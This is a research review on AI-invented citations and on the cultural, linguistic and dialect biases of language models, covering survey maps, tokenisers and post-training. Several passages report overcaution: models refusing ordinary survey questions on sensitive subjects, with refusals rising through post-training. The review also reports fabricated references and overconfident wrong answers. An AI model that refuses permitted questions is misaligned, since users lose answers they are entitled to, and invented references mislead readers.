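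Research-integrity specialists welcomed the ban but doubted anyone could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). The demand for incontrovertible evidence is sensible because İlter's software flagged so many real references, but it means a person has to examine each case. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier that tools exist and the hard part is testing and installing them, since they soon go out of date as the models and their users change.

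Better models may reduce the problem faster than bans do. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated a 2023 test in which 55% of ChatGPT's references were fake, and found that recent models rarely invent references, though some still do. Academic search tools such as Elicit and Consensus almost never invent them, according to Tay, a librarian who tested 100 references, because they retrieve real papers and use ordinary code to verify each citation. But Tay found that these tools still cite real papers for claims the papers don't support.

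The published counts don't yet reflect the newest models. Biomedical papers take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, so the fake references that Topaz and colleagues found in early 2026 came from manuscripts written in 2025 or earlier. Queen and Zou tested models released as late as September 2026, and papers written with the newest models will mostly appear in 2027. If the rate of invented references hasn't fallen by the end of 2027, the most likely reasons are that many authors still use older or cheaper models without search, or that paper mills don't care whether their references exist.

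## What cultural and linguistic biases have been measured

Researchers measure bias in a model's values by comparing its answers to survey questions with those of people in many countries. They use this comparison because they can't look up the correct opinion on a subject such as divorce, the way they can search a catalogue of publications to see whether a reference exists.

### The cultural map

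The World Values Survey has questioned people in most parts of the world since 1981, and researchers often combine its data with those of the European Values Study. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used such data to map countries on two axes. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which put physical and economic security first, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and taking part in politics. The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values. *Inglehart’s values*, from the Stockholm research institute IFFS, lists the questions behind the vertical axis, which cover how important God is in the respondent's life, whether abortion can be justified, how proud people are of their nationality, and whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing.

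Researchers who study language models usually ask ten questions. Besides these four subjects, they cover happiness, trust in other people, signing petitions, homosexuality, political priorities and the qualities that children should learn. Software averages each country's answers to each question, subtracts the mean for all countries and divides by the standard deviation. If the mean importance of God is 7 out of 10 and the standard deviation is 2, a country with an average of 3 scores −2. A method called principal component analysis then combines a country's ten scores, z₁ to z₁₀, into a weighted sum:

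w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₀z₁₀

The method picks the weights whose sums spread the countries out as widely as possible. It then picks a second set whose sums also spread the countries widely but are uncorrelated with the first sums. After rescaling to match the published map, the two sums are each country's coordinates.

Researchers place a model on the map by telling it to answer as an ordinary human being and applying the same calculation to its ten answers. A country's point averages the answers of a thousand or more people, whereas a model may give the same answer every time. A model can therefore average 10 on a ten-point scale, which no country does, so it can land far from any country.

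### Where models land

In 2024, Tao and colleagues found that five GPT models clustered near English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the method with six American models, one European, four Chinese and AceGPT, a Saudi-Chinese model for Arabic. Most of these models are small, and none is among the strongest of late 2026. These are the positions of seven of them on a map based on 88 countries:

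| Model | Developer's origin | Self-expression | Secular-rational |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | US | 3.66 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | US | 6.05 | −1.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | US | 1.28 | 0.39 |
| Mistral-7B | Europe | 3.66 | −1.51 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | China | 1.81 | 3.96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | China | 3.38 | −0.60 |
| Yi-6B | China | 3.28 | 0.53 |

Ten of the 12 models answered enough questions to have a position, and all ten were on the self-expression side of the horizontal axis. Their average, (2.97, 0.59), is close to the (3.35, 0.50) that Tao and colleagues found for the GPT models. It also fits a 2023 finding by Atari and colleagues that models' answers to psychological tests most resemble those of WEIRD populations. But the models are similar only on the horizontal axis. On the vertical axis, which covers religion, authority and national pride, they range from −1.72 to 3.96, so the average represents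 them poorly.

The other two models refused some questions. Llama 3.1 8B declined all 30 wordings of the questions about whether homosexuality and abortion are justifiable, and AceGPT declined the question about national pride. Cultures differ most on such subjects, so if safety training makes more models refuse questions about them, the map will work for fewer models.

Nguyen and Ahmad also measured how steady the answers were. The 30 wordings combined three tones (neutral, friendly and combative) with ten descriptions of the respondent. The researchers also asked each question ten times in the same words. For each model and question they calculated

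noise-to-signal ratio = (spread over repeats + spread over wordings) / spread between models

where each spread is a standard deviation. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases. A change of tone alone moved Mistral-7B by 2.41 units, which is comparable to the distance between some countries, but it moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.11. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer about homosexuality in 25 of 29 rewordings, though typically by only about one point on the ten-point scale.

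The denominator of these ratios is the spread between models, so a high ratio means that the questionnaire can't reliably distinguish one model from another. It isn't evidence against the finding that the models lean the same way. If all 12 gave nearly the same Western answer, their shared lean would be obvious, but the spread between them would be tiny and the ratio could be high.

Nguyen and Ahmad nevertheless think the questionnaire may account for much of the lean. If the training text explained everything, they argue, models built for Chinese or Arabic users should be closer to those populations. Yet the Qwen models are firmly on the self-expression side, and AceGPT has no position. The evidence also comes from ten questions, all asked in English, and they acknowledge that they don't know how the Chinese and Arabic models would answer in their main languages. They have found a gap in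 the evidence for the training-text explanation but haven't shown that the questionnaire produces the lean.

A similar bias appears with a different questionnaire, so the ten questions of the cultural map can't be its only source. *Toward Responsible and Epistemically Grounded Multilingual LLMs for Computational Social Science* (Zaghouani, 2026) describes a study by Sukiennik and colleagues that compared ten models with 20 countries, using a survey by the psychologist Geert Hofstede. The models' answers converged on moderate positions and matched the United States better than any other country, wherever the developer was based.

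### Advice on family and work

People rarely ask a chatbot to rate the importance of God from 1 to 10, so its survey answers may not predict the advice it gives. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) wrote ten personal dilemmas instead of survey questions. In one, an eldest child could pursue a career abroad, but ageing parents need support at home. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 840 replies to users from ten countries. Two other models scored each reply from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist).

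The dilemmas came in English or in the user's language, with or without a sentence such as "I am from India". This separates the effect of language from that of a stated country:

| Dilemma | Average score |
|---|---|
| English, no country | 4.23 |
| Local language, no country | 3.94 |
| Local language, country stated | 3.74 |
| English, country stated | 3.71 |

By default, the advice was individualist. Stating a country moved it toward family and community more than translating the dilemma did. Once the country was stated, using the local language made almost no difference on average. It made Claude slightly more collectivist and Gemini slightly more individualist, but each shift was only about 0.14 points, which is weak evidence of a real difference.

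The scoring models had access to each user's country, which could have biased their scores, but Jeripity Venkata's own figures suggest it had little effect. The English dilemmas without a stated country have the same text for Americans and Nigerians, and the replies scored 4.23 for Americans and 4.17 for Nigerians.

The audit's comparison with local values is less secure because its benchmarks seem to use the wrong survey questions. Jeripity Venkata compared the scores with World Values Survey data and concluded that the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than local values, with the largest gap, 1.85 points, for Nigeria. Japan was the only exception, which Jeripity Venkata attributes to outdated stereotypes of a group-minded Japan. The audit uses question Q45 to measure attitudes to divorce and Q71 to measure deference to authority. However, IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024), an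 entry in a catalogue of survey data, lists Q45 as a question about greater respect for authority, and IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2023) lists Q71 as confidence in the government.

Five of the ten dilemmas depend on these two questions. In the dilemma about an unhappy marriage in Japan, the audit apparently compared advice about divorce with Japanese views of authority. The gaps for individual countries, including the reversal for Japan, are therefore unreliable. The comparison between language and stated country doesn't use the survey, so this problem doesn't affect it.

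Even the 4.23 is hard to interpret, because no human respondents answered the same dilemmas. In one dilemma, a doctor has recommended therapy for someone with severe anxiety, and the family objects. People in many collectivist societies might also advise going to therapy.

### A stable trait or an artefact of wording?

Some researchers treat a model's survey answers as a sign of values it has absorbed, while others suspect that the answers mostly reflect how the question is worded. In support of the second view, Nguyen and Ahmad cite a 2025 study of five leading models by Khan and colleagues, which found that cultural results were unstable, generalised poorly from one issue to another and were hard to steer. Nguyen and Ahmad also found a wording effect in their own work. They had asked about "the role of God" to get around a refusal, and this made the question the noisiest of the ten. When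 they restored the survey's original wording, its median noise-to-signal ratio fell from 1.45 to 0.95.

The two sides are partly arguing about different claims. Models' tendency to lean toward self-expression has held across changes of model and tone, and the friendly and combative tones pushed the average further in that direction. But a finding that a particular model resembles one Western country more than another often doesn't hold when the tone changes.

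Consistent answers wouldn't be enough to show that a model has something like a value either. GPT-4o-mini was among the most consistent models, but it always gave homosexuality the maximum score of 10, which could just reflect a tendency to choose the end of the scale on this subject.

A better measurement would use hundreds of questions in several languages, with professional translations and a set of rewordings fixed in advance. Researchers would give the same rewordings to people, who also change their answers when the wording changes. They would check whether a model's position on half of the questions predicted its position on the other half, and whether it predicted the model's advice on dilemmas that people in each country had also answered. If it did, and if rewording changed the model's answers no more than it changed people's, the model could reasonably be said to have a stable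 trait. If its position depended mainly on tone, language or the choice of questions, the sceptics would be right that it has no such trait.

### Names, foods and local facts

Tests of cultural knowledge draw on what local people would recognise. Zaghouani describes CAMeL, a test by Naous and colleagues (2024) that contrasts Arab and Western names, foods and drinks. Models had to complete natural Arabic sentences. For instance, "beer" would probably be a poor completion for a sentence about what friends drink after evening prayers. The models chose Western items too often, including those trained only on Arabic and those fine-tuned for it.

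In a 2025 follow-up, Naous and Xu found that models had particular trouble with Arabic names and terms that occur often in the training text but have several meanings. The name Amal, for example, is also the word for hope, and Arabic script has no capital letters to mark it as a name. The gap between Arab and Western items was smaller in English than in Arabic, so a researcher who tests a model's knowledge of Arab culture in English may overestimate it.

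Everyday habits are harder to test, because a question such as "When do people in this region usually have dinner?" can have several acceptable answers. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (2026), part of a regular competition in language technology, therefore collects answers from at least five native speakers for each of its 33 datasets. For the newest datasets, the organisers chose speakers who had spent at least half their lives in the region.

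Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MSQA*, instead wrote 1,064 questions that each have one correct answer. Native speakers drew them from local sources in 11 languages and covered history, beliefs, customs, expressions and cultural symbols. These are percentages for five of the 21 models, which answered each question five times:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.9 | 29.6 | 2.6 |
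| GPT-5.5 | 55.1 | 43.2 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50.4 | 48.0 | 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.5 | 21.7 | 38.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 24.9 | 65.3 | 9.8 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro also graded the answers, but it compared them with a fixed key, which left little room for favouring its own.

The question sets differ in difficulty, so a lower score in Japanese than in Portuguese doesn't prove that a model has learned less about Japan. But two models can still be compared on the same local-knowledge questions. Doubao 2.0 Pro, from the Chinese company ByteDance, scored 11 points higher than GPT-5.5 in Chinese and 20 points lower in Japanese.

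Users get little warning of these gaps, because most models were right only 20–50% of the time even when they reported more than 90% confidence. Web search improved GPT-5.2's score by four or five points but did not improve DeepSeek-V3.2's. Chen and colleagues suggest that search engines index many local sources poorly, and that models sometimes fail to use the evidence they find. The team found direct English evidence for only 43 of the 913 questions in other languages, so a search in English would often miss the answer.

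### Missing knowledge or the wrong language?

A model that fails a question in Yorùbá about Nigeria may not know the fact, or may know it but handle Yorùbá badly. Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026), in *NaijaFacts*, separated these causes. They asked eight models 100 questions about population and health statistics, in five languages, and adapted each question to Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. The table shows the average percentage of right answers:

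| Language of question | About the US | About the UK | About Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50.2 | 49.2 | 20.1 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 44.2 | 44.9 | 17.5 |
| Hausa | 35.1 | 35.2 | 15.1 |
| Igbo | 33.5 | 34.2 | 13.2 |
| Yorùbá | 26.6 | 27.5 | 11.2 |

In English, models scored about 30 points lower on questions about Nigeria than on questions about Britain or America. Their scores fell another 9 points when the questions about Nigeria were asked in Yorùbá. Allowing English answers to questions in Nigerian languages changed scores by less than two points, so the lower scores in those languages weren't just due to difficulty writing in them.

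Some of the 30 points may have another cause. A single 2024 health survey supplied 81 of the 100 Nigerian answers, and its final report came out only in 2025, perhaps too late for some models' training. Afolabi and colleagues reply that the models did no better on Nigeria's 2006 census, answering 9.2% correctly, but only three questions concern that census.

Accuracy depends on the kind of fact at least as much as on the place. On English questions about all 54 African countries, Claude Opus 5 got 98% right on politics and 96% on culture, but only 26% on official statistics, which a demographer would need. Many web pages name a country's capital or president, while its fertility rate may appear mainly in a table inside a PDF. The culture score is far above those in Chen and colleagues' test because the questions covered well-known facts, such as famous landmarks.

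### Do models hallucinate more about little-documented places?

Training text about a little-documented place usually has a higher singleton rate, so the theory predicts more errors about that place after pretraining. A finished model could avoid these errors by declining to answer, but most rarely do. On Chen and colleagues' questions, every model except two versions of Claude declined to answer about a tenth of the time or less. Models that rarely decline will usually make more false statements about places they know less about.

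Studies that compare hallucination across languages have mixed results. In *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models*, Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi (2024) had models write biographies in 19 languages and found that hallucination varied, especially between languages with a lot of text and those with little. *Investigating Hallucination in Conversations for Low Resource Languages* (2025) tested six models that are now old and found few hallucinations in Mandarin conversations but more in Hindi and Farsi.

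In *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, Thoresen and Smart (2026) gave models a Wikipedia passage and a question the passage answers. With the four larger models (12 to 70 billion parameters), 18–27% of answers in Icelandic contained something the passage didn't support, compared with 1–3% in English. But the software that detected these errors may raise more false alarms in languages with less training text. It also splits Icelandic words into more tokens and checks each one, which may inflate the gap between the languages. Because the passage supplied the facts, the study tests how well models read Icelandic, which has little to do with how rarely a fact appears in the training text.

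The largest study, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025), tested six families of open models on questions that call for long answers in 30 languages. Models produced more hallucinated words in languages with a lot of online text, but only because their answers were longer. After adjusting for length, the researchers found no apparent connection between the hallucination rate and how much text a language has online. Their detector was imperfect, and human annotators checked only five of the languages, all with plenty of text.

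These results don't refute the prediction, because the language of a question doesn't determine how well documented its subject is. A question in Icelandic may concern a well-documented subject such as Napoleon, and a question in English may concern a poorly documented one such as a village in Chad. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues based their questions on Wikipedia articles, so every subject had at least some documentation. Afolabi and colleagues varied the place but counted refusals as wrong answers, so their figures are not hallucination rates. Repeating their test with refusals counted separately would measure the effect directly.

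### The language of the question

Models can also give worse answers in some languages when the question isn't about a particular culture. Jain and Chopra (2026), in *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, wrote 20 requests for advice on subjects such as health, business and education, with no reference to any culture. Five models with 8 to 32 billion parameters answered each request ten times in each of six languages, and another model graded the answers. Answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew were consistently worse than those in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese.

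To check whether the grader was biased against Hindi, Jain and Chopra translated some answers in both directions. English answers translated into Hindi scored higher than Hindi answers translated into English, so the difference was in the answers themselves.

The content of the answers also changed with the language of the prompt. After the answers were translated into English, a model asked which culture each one reflected chose the culture associated with the original language for most of them. Matching culture to language may suit a Hindi speaker in Delhi but mislead one in London. A scientist who translates a prompt to make a study more international may also change the assumptions behind the answers, as well as their wording.

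In Afolabi and colleagues' test, the strongest models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, answered questions about British and American statistics nearly as accurately in Nigerian languages as in English. Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 gave about two thirds fewer correct answers in the Nigerian languages than in English. The gap that Jain and Chopra found in small and medium-sized models may therefore be much narrower in the best current models, at least for short factual answers.

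### Dialect prejudice

Dialect can affect both the answers a model gives a person and how it describes them. In 2024, Hofmann and colleagues gave models texts in African American English and standard American English and asked what the writers were like. As *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) recounts, the models gave comparatively positive descriptions of African Americans when a prompt named their race, but negative ones when only the dialect implied it. The contrast was greatest in newer models trained with human feedback.

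*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested this again with 2,019 tweets in African American English and standard English versions of the same tweets. Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4-era OpenAI model rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, rudeness and laziness. The researchers measured the gap as an effect size, the average difference between the paired ratings divided by the standard deviation of those differences. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

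All three models favoured standard English. When they rated the tweets one at a time, the gap was between 0.59 and 0.69 for articulateness but below 0.2 for determination. When they saw both versions together, the gaps usually grew, and DeepSeek-V3's rose by 52% on average. Several other versions of Llama didn't show this increase consistently. The largest gaps were on articulateness, incoherence and lack of sophistication, so part of the effect may reflect informal spelling and grammar. That doesn't easily explain why the models also rated the nonstandard version as less intelligent.

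Kondapally and colleagues also found that naming the dialect often increased the bias in side-by-side comparisons, which they present as contrary to the 2024 result. The two findings conflict less than this suggests, because Hofmann and colleagues named a race, which safety training teaches models to treat with care, while Kondapally and colleagues named a dialect.

The central finding of 2024 therefore still holds for these three models, but they also date from 2024, so the result doesn't show how the strongest models of late 2026 behave. The problem extends beyond American English. Kondapally and colleagues cite a study by Bui and colleagues in which models judged speakers of German dialects more negatively than speakers of standard German. A social scientist who uses a model to label posts for rudeness or aggression should have it score them one at a time and compare a sample of its scores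 with the judgements of people who speak the dialect.

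## Where cultural bias comes from and what reduces it

Chinese models lean toward self-expression values on surveys, much as American models do. Developers in both countries train on web text, split it into tokens by similar methods and use similar post-training, so any of these steps could cause the shared lean. The right remedy depends on which step is responsible.

### The languages people write in

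English dominates the training text that developers have described. Meta reported in 2023 that about 90% of Llama 2's pretraining text was in English and that every other identified language made up less than 0.2%. The number of people who speak a language is a poor guide to how much text it has. Churchill and Skiena suggest in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) that many people who speak Hindi, Bengali or Urdu write in English online to reach more readers.

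*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is often cited as evidence that this imbalance shapes models' values. The study told five American and five Chinese models to answer Hofstede's 24 questions as an average person from each of 20 countries, in all 20 countries' languages. The models' answers fitted the United States best. The Chinese models fitted American scores better than Chinese ones, and fitted American scores better than the American models did. Zaghouani writes that the models fitted American values better than those of their home countries, but this can only be true of the Chinese models, since the others' home country is the United States.

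The ranking depends heavily on the scoring method. The models gave middling answers for every country, so the best match by simple distance was India, whose real scores are in the middle. To correct for this, the researchers divided each country's distance from the average of all the countries by the models' error for that country. A score above 1 means the models did better than always guessing the average. The United States scored 1.99, Germany 1.13 and China 0.87. Fifteen of the 20 countries scored below 1.

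Countries whose main language has more web content also scored higher, as the training-text explanation predicts. But the United States is so far ahead on both measures that the correlation depends largely on that one country. National income also correlates strongly with the scores.

Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, also found no advantage for models answering as people from their own country. They asked three models to rate how important God is, from 1 to 10, as people of different ages, sexes and education levels from China, Slovakia and the United States. Real people in China give an average answer of 2.8, and 52% choose 1. Qwen3-4B, a Chinese model, mostly answered 7 or 8 in the Chinese roles. The researchers suspect that human raters had taught it to avoid sounding dismissive of religion, but they didn't test a version from before post-training.

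### How tokenisers divide a sentence

Developers usually build a tokeniser from a body of text. Software starts with single characters, joins the pair that most often occurs side by side into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary is full. Common English words soon become single tokens, while words in languages with little text in that body stay split into several tokens.

More text doesn't always help. The team behind *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) built an English and Nepali tokeniser that needed about 4.4 tokens per Nepali word. They raised the share of Nepali text twice, and the number didn't change. The cause was a rule from GPT-2 that lets software join letters only to other letters. Nepali writes most vowels as signs attached to a consonant. The rule doesn't count these signs as letters, so it cuts a word at every one. This is what it does to a short sentence, with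 the Nepali pieces in Roman letters:

| Sentence | Pieces | Fewest possible tokens |
|---|---|---|
| My name is Ram | My · name · is · Ram | 4 |
| मेरो नाम राम हो | m · e · r · o · n · ā · m · r · ā · m · h · o | 12 |

If the rule treated vowel signs as parts of words, the Nepali sentence could also fit into 4 tokens.

Churchill and Skiena measured the gap on 997 English sentences and their translations. The table shows how many tokens each language needs for every English token under three generations of OpenAI's tokenisers:

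| Language | GPT-2 and GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese (simplified) | 3.19 | 1.89 | 1.26 |
| Hindi | 7.51 | 4.83 | 1.59 |
| Telugu | 13.18 | 8.44 | 1.96 |
| Shan (Myanmar) | 19.09 | 15.33 | 8.10 |

Part of the improvement comes from a larger vocabulary, but this mainly helps the languages that its designers make room for. *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size* (2026) compares Qwen2.5's tokeniser with two that have much smaller vocabularies. The Qwen2.5 tokeniser needed 38–58% fewer tokens for Vietnamese, Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, but only 3–11% fewer for ten other languages.

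Other tokeniser designs use far fewer tokens for the languages that still need many. According to *The African Language Tax* (2026), Amharic needs 7.36 times as many tokens as English with GPT-4o's tokeniser but only 2.47 times as many with that of Google's Gemma 4. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) describes a tokeniser that uses 41.8% fewer tokens per word across 11 Indian languages than another with the same vocabulary size. *M-GATE* (2026) found that the choice of tokeniser alone can change the number of tokens a language needs by a factor of four to six.

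Single figures need some caution. *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) used the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 31 languages and reported 6.76 for Amharic with GPT-4o's tokeniser, close to Churchill and Skiena's 5.91. For Vietnamese, however, Câmara's figure was 3.56 and theirs was 1.50. The texts used in the two studies may store accented letters differently, which can greatly change the token count.

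When a language needs more tokens for the same content, its users pay more and can fit less into a prompt. Roy, Roy and Patel (2026), in *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, calculate that GPT-4o's 128,000-token limit holds only as much Bengali as 82,000 tokens would hold of English. The model may also learn from less text in that language. If a developer allots the same number of training tokens to every language, a language that takes five tokens per word gets a fifth as much text as one that takes a single token. Tokenisers can therefore worsen a model's knowledge of a place and its answers in the local language, but they don't explain why its opinions on divorce or religion lean one way.

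### Names that are also ordinary words

Splitting a word into fewer tokens can also do harm. In *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, Naous and Xu (2025) asked models to pick out the name of a place, person, dish or drink from short passages. They used the same passages with Arab and Western names, in Arabic and in English. In Arabic, Llama 3.3 70B found 95.6% of the Western places but only 80.7% of the Arab ones. In English, it found nearly all of both.

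Models struggled with names that appear fewer than ten times in a large web collection, but they also did badly on names that appear more than a million times, so a shortage of text does not fully explain the errors. Many of these common names are ordinary Arabic words, such as makloube, a dish whose name also means "flipped". A Western name in Arabic letters rarely has a second meaning, so models have less to confuse it with. Models did well on places in the Comoros, an Arab League country where most place names come from Comorian and mean nothing else in Arabic.

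Tokenisation makes this worse. A common word becomes a single token, which is the same whether the word is a name or an adjective. Accuracy was lower for names stored as one token than for names split into several. Models with very large Arabic vocabularies did worse on one-token names than models with medium ones, though the models also differ in other ways, so vocabulary size may not be the whole reason. Still, a developer who enlarges the vocabulary to process Arabic more efficiently might also make Arab names harder to recognise.

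### English in the middle layers

A model's internal processing can resemble English even when it reads and writes another language. Wendler and colleagues (2024) converted Llama 2's activity at each layer into a predicted word. When the model translated a French word into Chinese, the English equivalent was often the most probable word in the middle layers, and the Chinese word overtook it only near the end. Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku found processing that was less tied to English, with requests for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese activating many of the same features.

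Neither study tested whether American values enter a model along with the English words. The language of a question does affect the answer, which would hardly happen if models simply converted every question into English. In *The Alignment Veto*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) asked 26 models survey questions about 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. When they asked in Arabic, the models gave the same answer for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries on 66.5% of questions, compared with 46.5% in English. Inside three of the models, the researchers found features that responded strongly to Arabic text, but only weak features for particular countries. The language of the prompt therefore seems to influence the answer more than the country named in it does.

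### Before and after post-training

The clearest evidence on post-training comes from testing the same model at several stages. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained copies of the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models on one of two sets of example answers, WildChat or Alpaca. They asked the models 550 questions, such as whether a country should stop immigration, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. WildChat contains real conversations with GPT-3.5, which often avoided taking sides. Training on WildChat raised a small Llama model's share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points. Training on Alpaca raised the neutral share by one point and the supportive share by 15. Both versions had the same pretraining, so the examples must have caused the difference.

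Training on human preferences usually came next and changed models' stances less, because the preferred and rejected answers in standard collections mostly take the same side. One method still raised support on climate change by 27 points, though. When the researchers built preference data in which the two answers took opposite sides, the training could change a model's stance. Raters' values can therefore matter a great deal, but only if developers show them answers that differ in values.

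Bhatia and colleagues studied topics rather than countries, so their results don't show whether post-training moves a model closer to Americans. Two other comparisons suggest that post-training doesn't move all models in the same direction. *Whose Norms?* (2026) tested whether models put a person's own preferences above the norms of their culture. Post-training moved Llama, and slightly moved Qwen, toward personal preferences, but it moved DeepSeek and Mistral toward cultural norms.

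Zahraei and colleagues found that later training mainly added refusals. Over three stages of post-training, OLMo 32B refused 9%, then 19%, then 36% of 29 sensitive questions, on subjects such as homosexuality and domestic violence. The answers it did give became no less accurate. They scored 0.60, 0.67 and 0.67, where 1 matches a country's average answer and 0.67 is one step away from it on a four-point scale.

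The researchers also argue that models often hold back accurate answers. When a model refused, they used its token probabilities to work out which answer it would have picked. These answers scored 0.718 on average, against 0.690 for the answers that models gave freely. The gap is small, and the two sets of questions were mostly different, so the refused questions may have been easier. The differences between subjects are more useful. Models often refused questions about homosexuality but were fairly accurate when they answered. They readily answered questions about gender equality but got them wrong, and changing how often models refuse can't correct those answers.

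Very little of this bias comes from language itself. Arabic uses many ordinary words as names, which no developer can change, and developers can only partly offset differences in how much has been written in each language. But they do choose the rules for splitting text, the example answers and what the model refuses. Of the 26 models, GPT-5 had the highest accuracy on sensitive questions and refused them hardly more often than harmless ones, so a capable assistant doesn't need to refuse heavily. It is still unclear how much of the models' shared lean on values existed before post-training. Training the same base model with raters from different countries would help settle this.

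### Naming the country

The easiest remedy is to tell the model which country to answer for. Tao and colleagues tested this on GPT models in 2024, using the cultural map. According to Czolgowski and Iyasele's summary, country prompting brought the later models' answers closer to those of 71–81% of countries but made no improvement for the rest. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) found similar gains in open-weight models. Software that searched for better wording increased the average gain for some models, but some countries still didn't benefit.

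*DiSCo* (Arora, Saraogi and colleagues, 2026) took 304 questions about food, family and leisure from an existing test, BLEnD, and reworded them so that none named a country. Six recent models chose among four answers to each question, each typical of a different place. When the prompt gave no location, the models chose British or American answers about 35% of the time, although these were only two of 12 cultures. When the prompt gave the user's location, they picked the matching answer 43–57% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Also asking for something locally appropriate raised this to 50–66%.

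Every culture benefited, but Ethiopia, Northern Nigeria and Assam benefited least. The gap between these three and the best-documented cultures (Britain, the United States, South Korea and China) grew in all six models. A method that raises the average can therefore widen the gap for the people models already serve worst. Listing a cultural fact for each of the four answers in the prompt, without naming a country, barely changed the models' choices.

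The wording of the request also matters. Zahraei and colleagues compared telling a model "Imagine you are Egyptian" with asking it how an average Egyptian would respond. On sensitive questions, asking about the average person improved accuracy 2.6 times as much as role-play did, and it reduced refusals. The answers moved closer to each country's average, but they also became more alike, and their overall match with the real spread of opinion got slightly worse.

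### Asking in the local language

Evidence is mixed on whether translating a question into the local language produces more local answers. In Zahraei and colleagues' test, switching from English to Arabic, Persian or Turkish lowered scores by 0.05 on average, and nearly every model did worse, including those specialised in Arabic. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite a study of 64 countries by Liu, Kaneko and Chu in which matching the language to the country helped modestly.

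Zahraei and colleagues note that they can't separate a model's grasp of a culture from its weaker command of the language. Prompting in Persian might help a model that handles the language well but hurt one that handles it badly. In Jeripity Venkata's test of personal advice, translation added almost nothing once the prompt named the country. A researcher who needs to distinguish Iraq from Sudan would probably do better to ask in English and name the country, then check a sample in Arabic.

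### Retraining, steering and regional models

Fine-tuning on survey answers changes the model itself, so users don't have to name a country in the right way. Czolgowski and Iyasele tried this in September 2026. They scored error from 0 to 1 by multiplying the share of a model's answers that would have to move to match the real ones by how far they would have to move. For Bielik, a Polish model with 11 billion parameters, the five groups with the largest errors were all American. They trained Bielik on the most common answers those groups had given to 236 survey questions unrelated to religion. The training took under 15 minutes on one processor.

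Bielik's error on the question about God then fell by 16.8% on average for the five groups, even though the training data had left out that subject. For American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, it fell from 0.365 to 0.289. But the training also made Bielik's answers more religious for everyone. Its error for Chinese groups rose by 50% on average, and the five groups with the highest error were now all Chinese. The average error across all the untrained groups did not rise significantly, because improvements for Slovaks offset the increase. The same procedure raised Qwen3-4B's error by 13.9% for the five Chinese groups it was meant to help.

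This experiment tested one survey question, so it can't show how often such side effects occur. It also used only the most common answer in each group as training data, which gives a model no information about people who disagree. One way to prevent the spillover is to train a separate add-on for each group and let the user choose between them. Czolgowski and Iyasele describe OpinionGPT, a model with eleven such add-ons.

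Steering changes a model's internal activity while it answers, without changing its parameters. Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) recorded how this activity changed when a prompt named a country, then added the same change when the prompt didn't. The answers became more local, and were more varied and less stereotyped than when the prompt named the country. This suggests that steering avoids the main drawback of country prompting. But the tests covered local facts and habits, not opinions, and steering requires access to a model's internals, which users of commercial chatbots don't have.

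Regional models can have a tokeniser suited to local languages from the start. The tokeniser in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) cuts the average number of tokens per word for eight Indian languages from 3.55 to 2.18. The benefit can extend to neighbouring languages. Câmara found that a vocabulary built for Brazilian Portuguese needed about 24% fewer tokens for Guarani and Quechua than the best global tokeniser. However, the Brazilian vocabulary doesn't cover many other scripts, and up to half of the text in them was replaced with a marker for unknown characters.

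Local values are harder to obtain. Câmara, who runs a company that develops its own models, argues that most "national" models are American or Chinese models with some local training added, and that they keep most of what they learned in their original training. Nguyen and Ahmad found no sign that AceGPT's Arabic training had moved it toward Arab values. ALLaM, another Arabic model, did better at distinguishing between countries, giving all 14 Arabic-speaking countries the same answer on only 22.6% of questions, about a third of the usual rate. But it also had the largest refusal gap, declining sensitive questions 37.6 percentage points more often than harmless ones. A model's label is weak evidence of how well it represents a region, so a scientist would have to test the model on local survey data.

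### What should a model match?

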